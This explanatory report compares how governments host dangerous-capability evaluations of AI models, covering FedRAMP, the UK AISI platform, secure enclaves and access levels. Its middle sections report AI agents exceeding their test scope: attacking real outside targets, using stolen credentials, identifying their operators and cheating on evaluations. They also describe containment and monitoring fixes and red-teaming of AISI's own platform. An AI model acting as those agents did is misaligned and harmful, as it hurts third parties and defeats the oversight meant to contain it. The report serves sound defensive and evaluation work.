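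Companies that want to host High data for the first time may face a gap, because Rev5 closes to new applicants on 11 June 2027 and the new High route has no firm opening date. They would have to rush into a scheme that ends in 2028 or wait for one that isn't ready. FedRAMP could still move either date.

The team has an easier option, because clouds that already hold a High authorization under Rev5 keep it for now. The first three phases of 20x covered only services that run on another company's certified infrastructure, and FedRAMP is still working out rules for companies that operate their own data centres. Until the end of 2028, the American option for hosting dangerous biology data is probably the same kind of cloud the team could have chosen in 2024, with newer monitoring rules.

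### What a certificate for an AI service gives an evaluator

Even if the developer in the invented test sells a chatbot with a full Class C certification, that certification does little to settle whether the team can send questions to the developer's new model.

A certificate applies to a named offering, and the model being tested hasn't been released. Since 10 November, marketplace pages have shown a description and an availability date for each certified service within an offering, so the team can check whether the service it was given access to is listed. A temporary copy of the model on a research cluster is almost certainly not listed. A private connection to the servers that run the commercial product might be, but the developer would have to confirm it.

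FedRAMP's scope rules cover whatever can directly affect customers' information, not which requests a model refuses. A certificate therefore isn't evidence that the model's filters work, and it doesn't oblige the developer to switch them off for testers. Access to a model without safeguards still depends on the agreement between the developer and the government.

The 2026 rules help most with new model versions. FedRAMP acknowledges in its own review that the old approach effectively forced providers to build separate government versions that were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. The advisory firm Aprio, in *A Guide for Certified Cloud Service Providers CSPs Rev5 to FedRAMP 20x* (2026), expects that a provider can now run one commercial cloud and deliver new features to government as it does to everyone else.

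How quickly that happens depends on how a provider classifies a change. Routine changes need no notice. An "adaptive" change, which brings no substantial new risk, needs notice within ten business days after the provider finishes it. A "transformative" change, which agencies must assess in depth, needs notice 30 business days before the provider starts it. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary doesn't place new AI models in any of these categories. Swapping one version for the next on the same servers looks adaptive. Letting the model run code and browse the web for the first time looks more like a transformative change. The 30 business days' notice would then take six weeks, longer than both the invented test and the 30 days of early access that the June 2026 order allows the government.

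Agent tools raise a second problem because they may pass data to other companies. A search tool, for example, sends the team's query to a search provider. Certified services may rely on uncertified ones under certain conditions. Since 2 November, the marketplace has listed each offering's outside resources, separating the certified ones from the rest. For the hacking tests, that list would be worth reading before the certificate.

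The new definition of a reportable incident covers only events that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. If an AI agent broke out of the service and attacked a third party's website without touching any agency's files, the provider might not have to report it under this rule, though other laws could apply. When an incident qualifies, a Class D service's first report can be due within 15 minutes.

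The certificate is most useful for the second AI model, which grades the answers. FedRAMP was built to cover this kind of use, in which an ordinary commercial model with its safeguards on does a routine job for an agency. But the biology grader needs the expert answers, which are rated High, and a Class C service does not meet that level. The team could use a Class C service to summarize the hacking results, which are rated Moderate. It could grade the biology replies on a High-certified cloud, if one offers a good enough model, or have human experts grade them all.

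### Live checks and what they can miss

After the first pilot, FedRAMP concluded that indicators could show a service's security "in near real time" and replace yearly manual assessments while improving confidence. In GSA's announcement of the AI priority, its deputy administrator promised "a deeper understanding" of companies' security choices. Both statements come from officials judging their own reform. Comparing how many flaws each method found in the same service would test FedRAMP's claim, but the pilot recap doesn't give those counts.

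In 2025, FedRAMP's messages about a real emergency failed to reach providers with badly kept inboxes, so it began sending test messages. In July 2026 it sent one to every certified service and asked for a reply within a week. Providers of 652 services answered. Providers of the other ten did not, even after several reminders and, finally, approaches through their agency customers. Seven of those ten services held the equivalent of Moderate. All of these companies had passed a document-based review, but the live test exposed unresponsive providers that the reviews had missed. The test measures only whether providers read and answer messages, and a provider that answers promptly can still have poor firewalls.

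The opposing worry is that a check finds only what its author thought to look for. *FedRAMP 20x begins to take shape*, by Coalfire, a firm paid to assess cloud services, found the draft indicators reasonable but objected to ambiguous phrases such as "harden system configurations". Two providers could write different programs for the same indicator and both report full compliance. In the network example, the program might check every server on the inventory but miss one an engineer set up last month and never listed.

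The assessor's changed role makes this more likely. FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment* describes an assessor who checks the evidence that the provider supplies and vouches for its quality. An assessor who starts from the provider's data may never look for the missing server, although the old method had the same weakness because it began from the provider's own description of its system. FedRAMP also says it wants assessors to judge security decisions instead of ticking off controls one at a time, which is harder. How well they do this will depend on their skill and on how much time providers pay for, and the pilots were too small to settle the question.

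Someone at the agency must also be able to use the data. Waterman told the Board in December 2025 that most agencies had not updated their security policies as the law required, and he partly blamed FedRAMP for giving them no clear starting point. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP 2026 everything that matters from the April community meeting* reports that providers saw no reason to produce machine-readable evidence that agencies couldn't read, while agencies couldn't justify buying tools for evidence that didn't exist. FedRAMP is trying to end this deadlock by making providers produce the evidence first. For the Class D pilot, it set a goal that at least three agencies would issue an ATO based on one of the new packages.

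In December 2025 FedRAMP said that it would act as the independent assessor for the first three AI services that got priority, something it had never done before. This removed a usual safeguard, because FedRAMP also decided whether the services passed. Its director had already told the Board that all three would probably finish in January. The arrangement may have been the quickest way to give federal workers a chatbot, and FedRAMP's staff probably know the indicators better than anyone. But an official who relies on one of those certificates for test data should read the underlying evidence more carefully than usual.

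## How the UK AI Security Institute hosts its tests, 2024 to 2026

Britain has no central certificate that determines where a government team may test a model, so AISI has had to work out much of its own hosting. In May 2024 it released Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations. On 18 June 2026 it released an Engineering Playbook covering the computing infrastructure around Inspect. AISI wrote that most evaluation teams build this infrastructure from scratch and rarely document it.

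AISI built its research platform on Amazon Web Services (AWS), an ordinary commercial cloud. Its announcement of the Playbook does not state the highest classification of data the platform may hold. British rules require separate, formally accredited systems for SECRET material, so the platform is presumably for OFFICIAL data, including data marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. AISI may have other arrangements for classified work.

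### Five layers

The Playbook divides the platform into five layers, and other organizations can adopt any of them separately. The last column of the table shows how the layers apply to the invented test.

| Layer | What it provides | Use in the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Inspect, which runs and scores tests in a repeatable way | Puts the 200 biology questions to the model and collects the grades |
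| Isolate | Closed-off environments for untrusted code, with containment matched to the risk | Contains the hacking agent's tools and the practice network |
| Connect | A link to AI companies' models, with audit records and cost control | Carries prompts to the developer's machines |
| Run | The researcher's machine, data and computing power | Stores the expert answers and transcripts |
| Scale | Supercomputer-scale computing for the largest open-weight models | Runs a freely available model for comparison |

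In the hacking half of the test, Inspect sends the model a description of the task through Connect. The model replies with a command, perhaps to list the files on a machine. Inspect runs that command inside the sandbox and sends the output back to the model, which replies with another command. This can go on for hundreds of steps. The model may be on a server in another country, but its commands can affect any system the sandbox can reach.

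The team therefore has to secure two connections. The connection to the developer carries the test questions, so it mainly needs secrecy, while the connection from the sandbox to the rest of the world needs containment. An audit record of the first connection will include the commands the model requested, but a harmful command can still run unless a person or program checks each one beforehand.

Organizations outside AISI also use Inspect. METR, a non-profit evaluator, built its own cloud platform on it, and Apollo Research, another evaluator, replaced its in-house software with Inspect after a three-month trial, partly because Inspect already had secure sandboxes. AISI says other government institutions use Inspect and the sandboxing tools. These endorsements come from AISI's own announcement and mostly concern Inspect, which had been public for two years, so they are weak evidence about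 the newer layers. An organization that copies the whole design does not inherit any approval, so its own risk owner has to decide what the copy may hold.

According to AISI's job advertisement *Software Engineer*, the platform teams also host open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) for studies with human participants. Such a study might compare how well volunteers do a task with and without a model's help. Members of the public would then use the host, which would also hold personal data about them, so a team that had planned only for vetted colleagues would need to separate the two groups.

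### Isambard-AI and FRIDGE

When AISI tests a commercial model, the developer usually supplies the computing power, but AISI has to find its own for open-weight models, the largest of which need many specialized processors working together. When the government set up the institute in November 2023, it promised AISI priority access to the AI Research Resource, a national computing service. The service consists of two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and the much larger Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 Nvidia processors.

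AISI's announcement doesn't name the machine behind the Scale layer, but Isambard-AI is the obvious candidate. It suits open-weight models well, because weights that anyone can download don't need guarding. But universities and businesses share these machines, so the invented team would not want to put its expert answers on one unless something kept them separate from the hundreds of outside users. The team would also have to protect any copy of an open-weight model that it had trained further on dangerous biology.

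The FRIDGE project (Federated Research Infrastructure by Data Governance Extension) is working on this separation, though for other kinds of data. The Alan Turing Institute leads it, with University College London and the universities of Cambridge and Bristol. They want to set up trusted research environments inside the two supercomputers. A trusted research environment is a controlled workspace where approved researchers can analyse sensitive data, such as health records, without taking it away.

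Under the FRIDGE design, a researcher works inside an existing environment, called the host environment, and submits only the jobs that need a supercomputer. The host environment passes each job to a protected area of the supercomputer, known as a tenancy, and receives the results. The researcher never needs to work directly on the shared machine.

DARE UK, the research programme that FRIDGE belongs to, published an undated account of the project's first few months. The team had a working prototype that could send jobs out and return results safely. It had also designed the tenancy and was checking the design on Dawn, but had yet to deploy on Dawn or run further checks on Isambard-AI. The project may well have advanced since, but this account doesn't show that anyone could yet use Isambard-AI for sensitive data in this way.

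It also does not mention AISI. FRIDGE is designed to meet National Health Service standards and a common specification for trusted research environments, both written largely to protect people's privacy. Staff who check results before release from such an environment usually look for details that could identify a patient. They would need different training to recognize a transcript that could help someone grow a pathogen.

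Even so, the approach could suit the biology half of the invented test. The team could keep its questions and answers in the host environment and send jobs to an open-weight model in the tenancy. FRIDGE plans to publish its software, legal agreements and policies, so AISI or another evaluator could adapt them. The hacking half would be harder to fit in. Trusted research environments usually block internet access, which looked more like an advantage after July 2026, but the team would have to bring in every tool beforehand.

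### Attacking a copy of the platform

On 7 July 2026 AISI published the results of an attempt to break into its own platform with AI models. Its engineering, security and cyber teams spent two weeks testing a staging copy, which had the same defences as the live platform but no real data. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the teams assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access. A dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password could have that access.

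The engineers tried three ways of using AI to test the platform's security. In the first, a model read the source code as a security reviewer would. In the second, which they built as an Inspect evaluation, an AI agent in the staging copy tried to reach information closed to researchers. In the third, a security researcher directed a model and approved each action before it ran.

Several models found serious flaws that AISI hadn't known about, and AISI fixed them. The live platform had the same flaws, so its real data had been less secure than AISI believed. AISI gives no indication that anyone had exploited the flaws.

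The whole project used less than £1,000 of model time, and one model found the most notable flaw for under £150. These figures leave out salaries, which probably cost far more. Reading the source code took more staff time than either of the other methods, although it took little effort to start. It also produced the most reports of serious problems, but experienced engineers found that many were minor, deliberate or already dealt with elsewhere.

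The exercise also tested two alerting systems. A basic commercial one missed everything the autonomous agents did, while a more advanced one correctly flagged some of their aggressive behaviour. An assessor using a checklist could have accepted either product as evidence that AISI had monitoring in place.

AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed the most notable flaw, which is a reason to attack a system as well as read documents about it. However, AISI was testing its own work, and it published no count of the flaws or comparison with a human team given the same two weeks. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre had already published the results of a similar exercise with AISI. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that staff using frontier models at the centre's internal events found more than 400 software flaws in public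 sector systems, and that the flaws were then repaired.

The staging exercise was almost entirely about secrecy. AISI told the attacking agent to gain extra permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal login credentials. The exercise did not test whether an agent in a cyber test could harm people outside AISI.

### The incident of July 2026

Three weeks after that publication, AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs of one of its cyber tests, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the test had open internet access by design and reports no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

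Much of the hosting setup worked as intended. The agents ran on virtual machines separated from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out or attack AISI. After an alert arrived on the morning of 28 July, staff ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

Detection was much slower. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July and went on for more than two days before anyone noticed. The alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. AISI reviewed the transcripts afterwards with automated scans and expert readers, but most of the evidence had been available earlier.

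AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. Without it, the models might have seemed less capable than they were, which could have led a government to underestimate the threat. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both choices were common in the field. AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, but admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

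There had been some warning signs. According to summaries on its blog, AISI reported in April that an agent in a sandbox on its research platform had worked out which organization was running it, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed part of AISI's research timeline, despite countermeasures. On 21 July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. These results showed that agents would explore their surroundings and look for shortcuts, but not that they would act against outsiders. AISI says the extent and severity of the July behaviour surprised it.

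The test's design may also have contributed. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions made it appear that the agent couldn't finish the task within the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs with sound instructions, so correcting the mistakes would not have prevented all the misbehaviour.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and, in August, promised changes in three areas before it would resume them.

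The first was internet access. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and it began building them into its cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which agents practise attacks. Internet access had been the default for these tests, but staff must now justify it. In the invented test, the team might let the agent download tools from one approved software library and block everything else. A read-only copy of the library would be safer, since many sites that offer downloads also let visitors post messages or upload files.

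AISI also promised real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. This is hard because the agent is supposed to carry out attacks. The monitor has to distinguish an attack on the practice network from the same attack on an outside server before the command takes effect. Network controls make this easier by limiting which systems the agent can reach.

The remaining changes were to the design of the tests. AISI said evaluators should assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and should limit in advance how far it could get. AISI also added checks that each task is correctly described and that the agent can solve it by the intended route.

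On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three sets of changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluation activity. It called this the first phase and said that work remained. "Most" also implies that some activity had yet to restart.

In August, AISI was also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, which matters because earlier cyber tests had also allowed internet access. It planned an independent review by METR, but the two had not yet settled the scope. So far, only AISI has said that the new controls are in place. An outside review could check whether they work, ideally by giving a capable agent a strong reason to get around them.

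On 23 October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation into why the model behaved as it did. Better-behaved models would lower the risk, but AISI insists that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model acts unexpectedly. That seems right, especially for dangerous-capability testing, where evaluators often receive early versions whose behaviour nobody yet knows well.

### Whether accreditation would have helped

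Rules written to stop secrets from leaking did not by themselves determine what AISI's agents could reach. The rules were still of some use, since general security monitoring raised the alarm, and an accreditor might have caught the problem.

The American rules did not apply to AISI, but they are useful for comparison because they are specific. The invented team's host for the hacking tests had a Moderate rating, and the table compares the NIST controls for that level with AISI's changes.

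| AISI's change | Closest control at Moderate | Likely effect on a test like July's |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access only where justified | Block network traffic by default and allow exceptions | Someone would have had to approve open access, but could have done so |
| Monitoring built for the test | Automated tools for analysing events in near real time | General security monitoring might have been enough |
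| Tasks checked for errors, with limits on the agent set in advance | No close equivalent | Probably none |

So under the American baseline, officials might have had to discuss the internet connection. A careful official might have refused the connection or asked for a shorter list of permitted sites. But AISI had a reasonable argument for open access, since realistic tests need realistic conditions, and many officials would probably have accepted it in 2025. They would have signed an exception, and the test could have gone ahead much as it did.

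The date of that signature would have mattered, because the models had improved while AISI's judgement about internet access stayed the same. Accreditation schemes are mostly designed to catch changes to the system, such as new servers or a different supplier. An American agency is supposed to reconsider an ATO when the risk rises above what it agreed to tolerate, so a more capable model should in principle prompt a review, but a security officer who sees the same host running the same test may not realize that anything has changed.

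British rules at OFFICIAL would have required less. The NCSC's cloud principles make customers responsible for using a service safely, and its Cyber Assessment Framework calls for good monitoring without specifying what a model under test may connect to. Accreditation at SECRET would almost certainly have prevented the incident, because those networks are separate from the public internet. It would also have excluded uncleared researchers and made it much harder to use models that stay on developers' machines. Those are serious drawbacks when a list of permitted sites could have reduced the problem.

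More specific guidance came on 16 October that year, when three American agencies published ten practices for organizations that train and test highly capable agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term, which is now in the name of NIST's testing centre.) The agencies recommend a strict list of permitted network addresses, a monitored gateway for any traffic that must leave, and machines that testers use once and discard. They also recommend that operators plan to shut agents down if a monitor fails, and that senior leaders be satisfied with the level of risk before a test starts or resumes.

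These practices cover nearly everything AISI changed, and they define the problem differently from older security rules. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's stated or implied limits, even if no data is lost. The July behaviour would clearly count, but it might have fallen outside FedRAMP's 2026 reporting rule, which covers only threats to federal customer data.

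The practices are voluntary, so no system fails accreditation for ignoring them. Britain is at a similar stage. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, AISI said it wanted to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards and wasn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. The same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI and the NCSC would help develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. He also promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses.

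A risk owner can act without waiting for any of this. An approval for the invented team's hacking tests could name the models it covers, list the addresses those models may reach, and expire when the team receives a more capable model. Each renewal would take the team a little time, but it would require someone to review the internet connection again.

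## Sharing tests between developers, evaluators and governments

Such an approval would cover only the testing team's own host. Most tests also involve a developer, who won't hand over the model's weights. The evaluator would rather not hand over the test questions, because they could end up in the developer's training data, perhaps by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence that test material had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models.

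In practice, the evaluator usually exposes its benchmark to the developer. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that it could keep a benchmark private.

### What each side has to trust

| Arrangement | What the developer has to trust | What the evaluator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to the developer's servers | The evaluator's staff and the security of its login credentials | The developer's promise not to keep the questions, and its word about which model is answering |
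| Testing on the developer's premises | The visitors, including what they remember afterwards | The developer's staff and machines, which handle the questions |
| Secure enclave | The chip makers, the shared software and the limits on the evaluator's code | The same, with limits on the developer's code, and whoever verifies the chip's signature |

Remote access is the quickest to set up. It suits the hacking half of the invented test, because the agent's tools run in the team's own sandbox. Its weakness is that an evaluator can write a no-logging promise into a contract but can't easily check that it is kept.

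Working on the developer's premises helps most when evaluators need to read confidential documents or examine a model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing some information only to part of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. This protects the developer well but does little to protect the evaluator's test questions, which still pass through the developer's machines.

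A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the people who operate the computer can't read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to make a signing key. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts the memory with it. As each layer of software loads, the chip records a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes, and then signs the full set. The developer and the evaluator each check that the fingerprints match the software they agreed to, which is called attestation. Once both have approved the code, the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

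The code is harder to deal with than the data. A developer may regard part of the program that runs its model as a trade secret, but an evaluator can't safely approve a hidden program that might copy the questions out. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. Software then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of those functions can send data anywhere.

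Both sides still have to trust that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't work together to defeat the system. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype on Amazon's enclaves and lists known attacks on this kind of hardware, including side-channel attacks, which infer information from signals such as how long a chip takes to run an operation. Attestation lets participants reject software versions with known flaws, but it doesn't protect them from flaws that nobody has found yet.

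### The enclave trials

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the first trial with staff from AISI and Anthropic. They tested GPT-2, a public model from 2019, on five rows of a public biology dataset, in place of a secret model and secret test data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The total excludes the time each organization needed to approve its participation.

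*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial with real secrets on 27 August. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that was more than a year old. AVERI, a non-profit auditor, tested it on prompts that no model had processed before, taken from the reserve set of the safety benchmark AILuminate. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, and subjects such as hate speech and self-harm. The test ran on a single Nvidia H100 processor in Google's cloud. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

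Isaac and colleagues wrote that Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the responses either. The technical paper shows how far this confidentiality depended on trusting Google. Gemini's code contained proprietary functions that the engineers couldn't replace within the project, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could neither inspect all the code nor restrict all of it to the approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild Google's base software to confirm its fingerprints, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so Google was the developer, the cloud provider and the verifier. This arrangement still gives better protection than a promise not to keep logs, but it lacks the independent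 check that an enclave could in principle provide.

Trask and colleagues don't report how many prompts AVERI used, what the model scored or how long the test took. They put the loss of computing speed at less than 5%, a figure that comes from Nvidia's engineers in 2023, not from the Gemini trial. Larger models need many processors at once, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of communication between processors could leak information.

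In the invented test, an enclave would keep the biology questions away from the developer, but a secure host would still be needed because somebody has to read the answers. AVERI decrypted the outputs and its own staff graded them. If the government team did the same, its machines would hold dangerous transcripts and would still need the High baseline. An American team would probably also need a certified cloud and an ATO for the enclave, since the rules have no obvious exemption for data that a provider can't read. On 27 March, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study confidential evaluations (CAISI, 2026). The agreement could lead to voluntary standards, but it doesn't authorize any system.

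Enclaves are poorly suited to the hacking tests, because an agent needs tools and a network, while an enclave's designers try to block outgoing traffic. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tampered with its surroundings, because the software's fingerprint would no longer match. But the chip takes the fingerprint when the software loads, so it might miss a change the model made later. Encrypted memory also makes it harder for a security team to watch what an agent is doing.

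### Access levels

Where a test runs and how much access the evaluator has to the model are separate choices. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time | Added security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
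| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read replies and reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Misuse of an unfiltered model |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also train the model on custom data and see the probability it gives each word | Also evaluation methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | Competitors could work out parts of the design |
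| AL3, "white-box" | Also see and change the model's internal activity | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | An evaluator might reconstruct part or all of the weights |

Charnock and colleagues don't set a security standard for any level. They think that existing safeguards, such as controlled remote connections, enclaves and nondisclosure agreements, can handle the remaining risks at AL2. For white-box work they suggest keeping the weights on the developer's servers or bringing the evaluators on site.

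AL1 already includes access to the model with its safeguards off, so a security officer should not treat it as "low risk". AL3 adds more risk to the developer's intellectual property than to the public, unless the evaluator manages to take a copy of the weights.

Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave hosting, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain for giving auditors limited white-box access to closed models. An auditor could record and steer a model's internal activity inside an enclave, while the system would restrict and monitor whatever the auditor exported. No outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model when the paper appeared.

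### RAND's security levels

The most widely used scale for protecting model weights comes from RAND, an American research organization. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a limited, opportunistic attempt |
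| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

These levels don't translate into FedRAMP classes, because FedRAMP assigns a list of controls based on the harm a breach would cause, while RAND bases its levels on the attacker. A cloud could meet all 410 controls in the old High baseline without anyone having shown that it would withstand a foreign intelligence service. A store of model weights that met SL5 might still fail the High baseline because it had no alternative power supply.

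British tiers take account of attackers, so the comparison is a little closer. At OFFICIAL, the government doesn't promise to stop the most capable states, so it would be unreasonable to expect an ordinary OFFICIAL system to meet SL4 or SL5. But the tiers classify information, and departments choose their own controls, so one department's may protect against theft better than another's. Calling SECRET "SL4" would also wrongly imply that someone has tested SECRET systems against that level.

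No government issues an SL certificate either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which applies a similar scale to research ideas, calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". It sets out the protection an organization would probably need against a given attacker, and leaves the organization to decide which attackers matter. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns the top level into requirements for data centres, but it is a proposed standard with no official assessor.

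In RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) sketch an AI extension of FedRAMP with High, Medium and Low tiers based on the data's sensitivity and the impact of a breach. They leave the goal of stopping nation-states to a separate scheme, which would need new legislation and apply to every developer of high-risk models. They make this scheme mandatory because companies could decline to join a voluntary one if its requirements were too strict.

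### What developers ask of testers

Brundage and colleagues describe developers' agreements with outside testers as bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether developers routinely ask for anything like SL3, or for any particular security level.

The AISI incident in July 2026 and another involving Irregular, a private security firm, led OpenAI to reconsider its terms. Irregular was testing OpenAI models on hacking puzzles that it had meant to isolate from the internet. It told the models they were offline, but had misconfigured the environment. One fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, so a model broke into a real website, then found and used login credentials for it.

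On 4 August OpenAI (2026) announced that it would review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks". The review was to cover:

- how to identify higher-risk evaluations and agree on their scope
- requests for internet access or weaker safeguards
- isolation, monitoring and the handling of credentials
- when a tester must stop, and whom it must tell about an incident

OpenAI also promised to bring together other developers, government institutes and independent evaluators to discuss shared practices. Irregular said it was writing a paper on containment. OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of its review by late November, so testers have a list of topics but no public rules. The ten practices that American agencies issued in October cover many of the same topics and could be a starting point for contracts.

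Irregular's mistake shows why a developer would want to inspect a tester's network before switching off a model's filters. But a developer could also use stricter conditions to turn away an evaluator it finds inconvenient. Published minimum requirements would make that easier to spot.

### Agreements with governments and joint tests

CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then, according to the trade news site MeriTalk, it had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The new agreements allow tests before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day,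 and had signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share research and access to models. They published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI later gave both institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with documented weaknesses.

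UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release and before its weights were due to become public. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks on attacking the software inside the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the attack in one of its ten attempts.

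The institutes ran only a selection of their tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and based the model's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. They don't explain further, but one plausible reason is that they had to reach the model through someone else's servers and didn't want to send their best private questions there. Using a public benchmark avoids that risk. AISI planned to run its usual tests after the weights were released, when it could run the model on its own machines. Publishing the weights solves the problem of protecting both the weights and the tests, because the weights are no longer secret.

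### Moving protected information across the border

Two institutes can each run a test in-house and exchange only the findings. Sharing the test questions or a developer's confidential details is harder, and neither institute appears to have published how it does this. The general rules depend on the material being shared.

Classified questions are covered mainly by a General Security Agreement that the two governments made in 1961. Each promises to protect the other's secrets about as well as its own, but neither has to share anything. Before CAISI could send a classified question set to London, an American official would have to approve its release to Britain, and the people receiving it would need suitable clearances. A separate 1958 treaty covers nuclear weapons information.

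CUI is easier to share across borders. The 2016 CUI regulation lets an agency share it with a foreign government for a lawful purpose, unless a marking forbids release to foreigners. The agency should seek an agreement where feasible and encourage the recipient to protect the material. Britain can send test questions marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE to the United States under its usual rules for passing such material to another organization.

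CAISI generally can't pass on a developer's trade secrets without the company's consent or some other legal authority, so it is simpler for the developer to give each institute its own access. Even then, the US government can intervene, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. This matters to AISI, which the Washington think tank CEPA describes as the only non-American body that Anthropic had allowed to assess Claude Mythos before release.

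None of these arrangements makes one country's approval of a computer system valid in the other. A British risk owner may use a FedRAMP package as evidence, but must still decide whether the service suits the department's data. The FedRAMP certificate might cover a provider's data centres in Virginia but not those in London. An American official can't substitute a British department's risk decision for an authorization to operate (ATO), and the presumption of adequacy applies only to FedRAMP assessments. Both countries would have to separately approve any host they shared for a joint test.

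### Canada, Australia, Germany and France

Other governments have their own schemes for commercial clouds. The table describes them broadly as they stood in 2025.

| Country | Scheme | Level | Who assesses | Does it bind government users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Medium cloud security profile | Protected B, for sensitive unclassified data | The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reviews providers | Yes, for federal departments, which also authorize their own systems |
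| Australia | Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP) | Commonly PROTECTED | Private assessors endorsed by the Australian Signals Directorate | Federal bodies must follow the security rules behind it, but each makes its own decision |
| Germany | Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5) | Basic and additional criteria, with no classification tier | Independent auditors | Yes, in effect, through a minimum standard for federal bodies |
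| France | SecNumCloud | Sensitive data below the classified tiers | Approved evaluators; the national cyber security agency ANSSI decides | For particularly sensitive state data on commercial clouds, with some exemptions |

Australia's approach is closest to Britain's, since an IRAP report informs a decision but doesn't replace it. Canada's is closer to FedRAMP and draws on the same NIST controls. France also requires SecNumCloud providers to be shielded from non-European law, a condition that engineering can't meet. An American-owned cloud with a FedRAMP High certification would fail on ownership alone, so American companies have licensed their technology to French-controlled ventures.

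## What the two regimes cost in money and time

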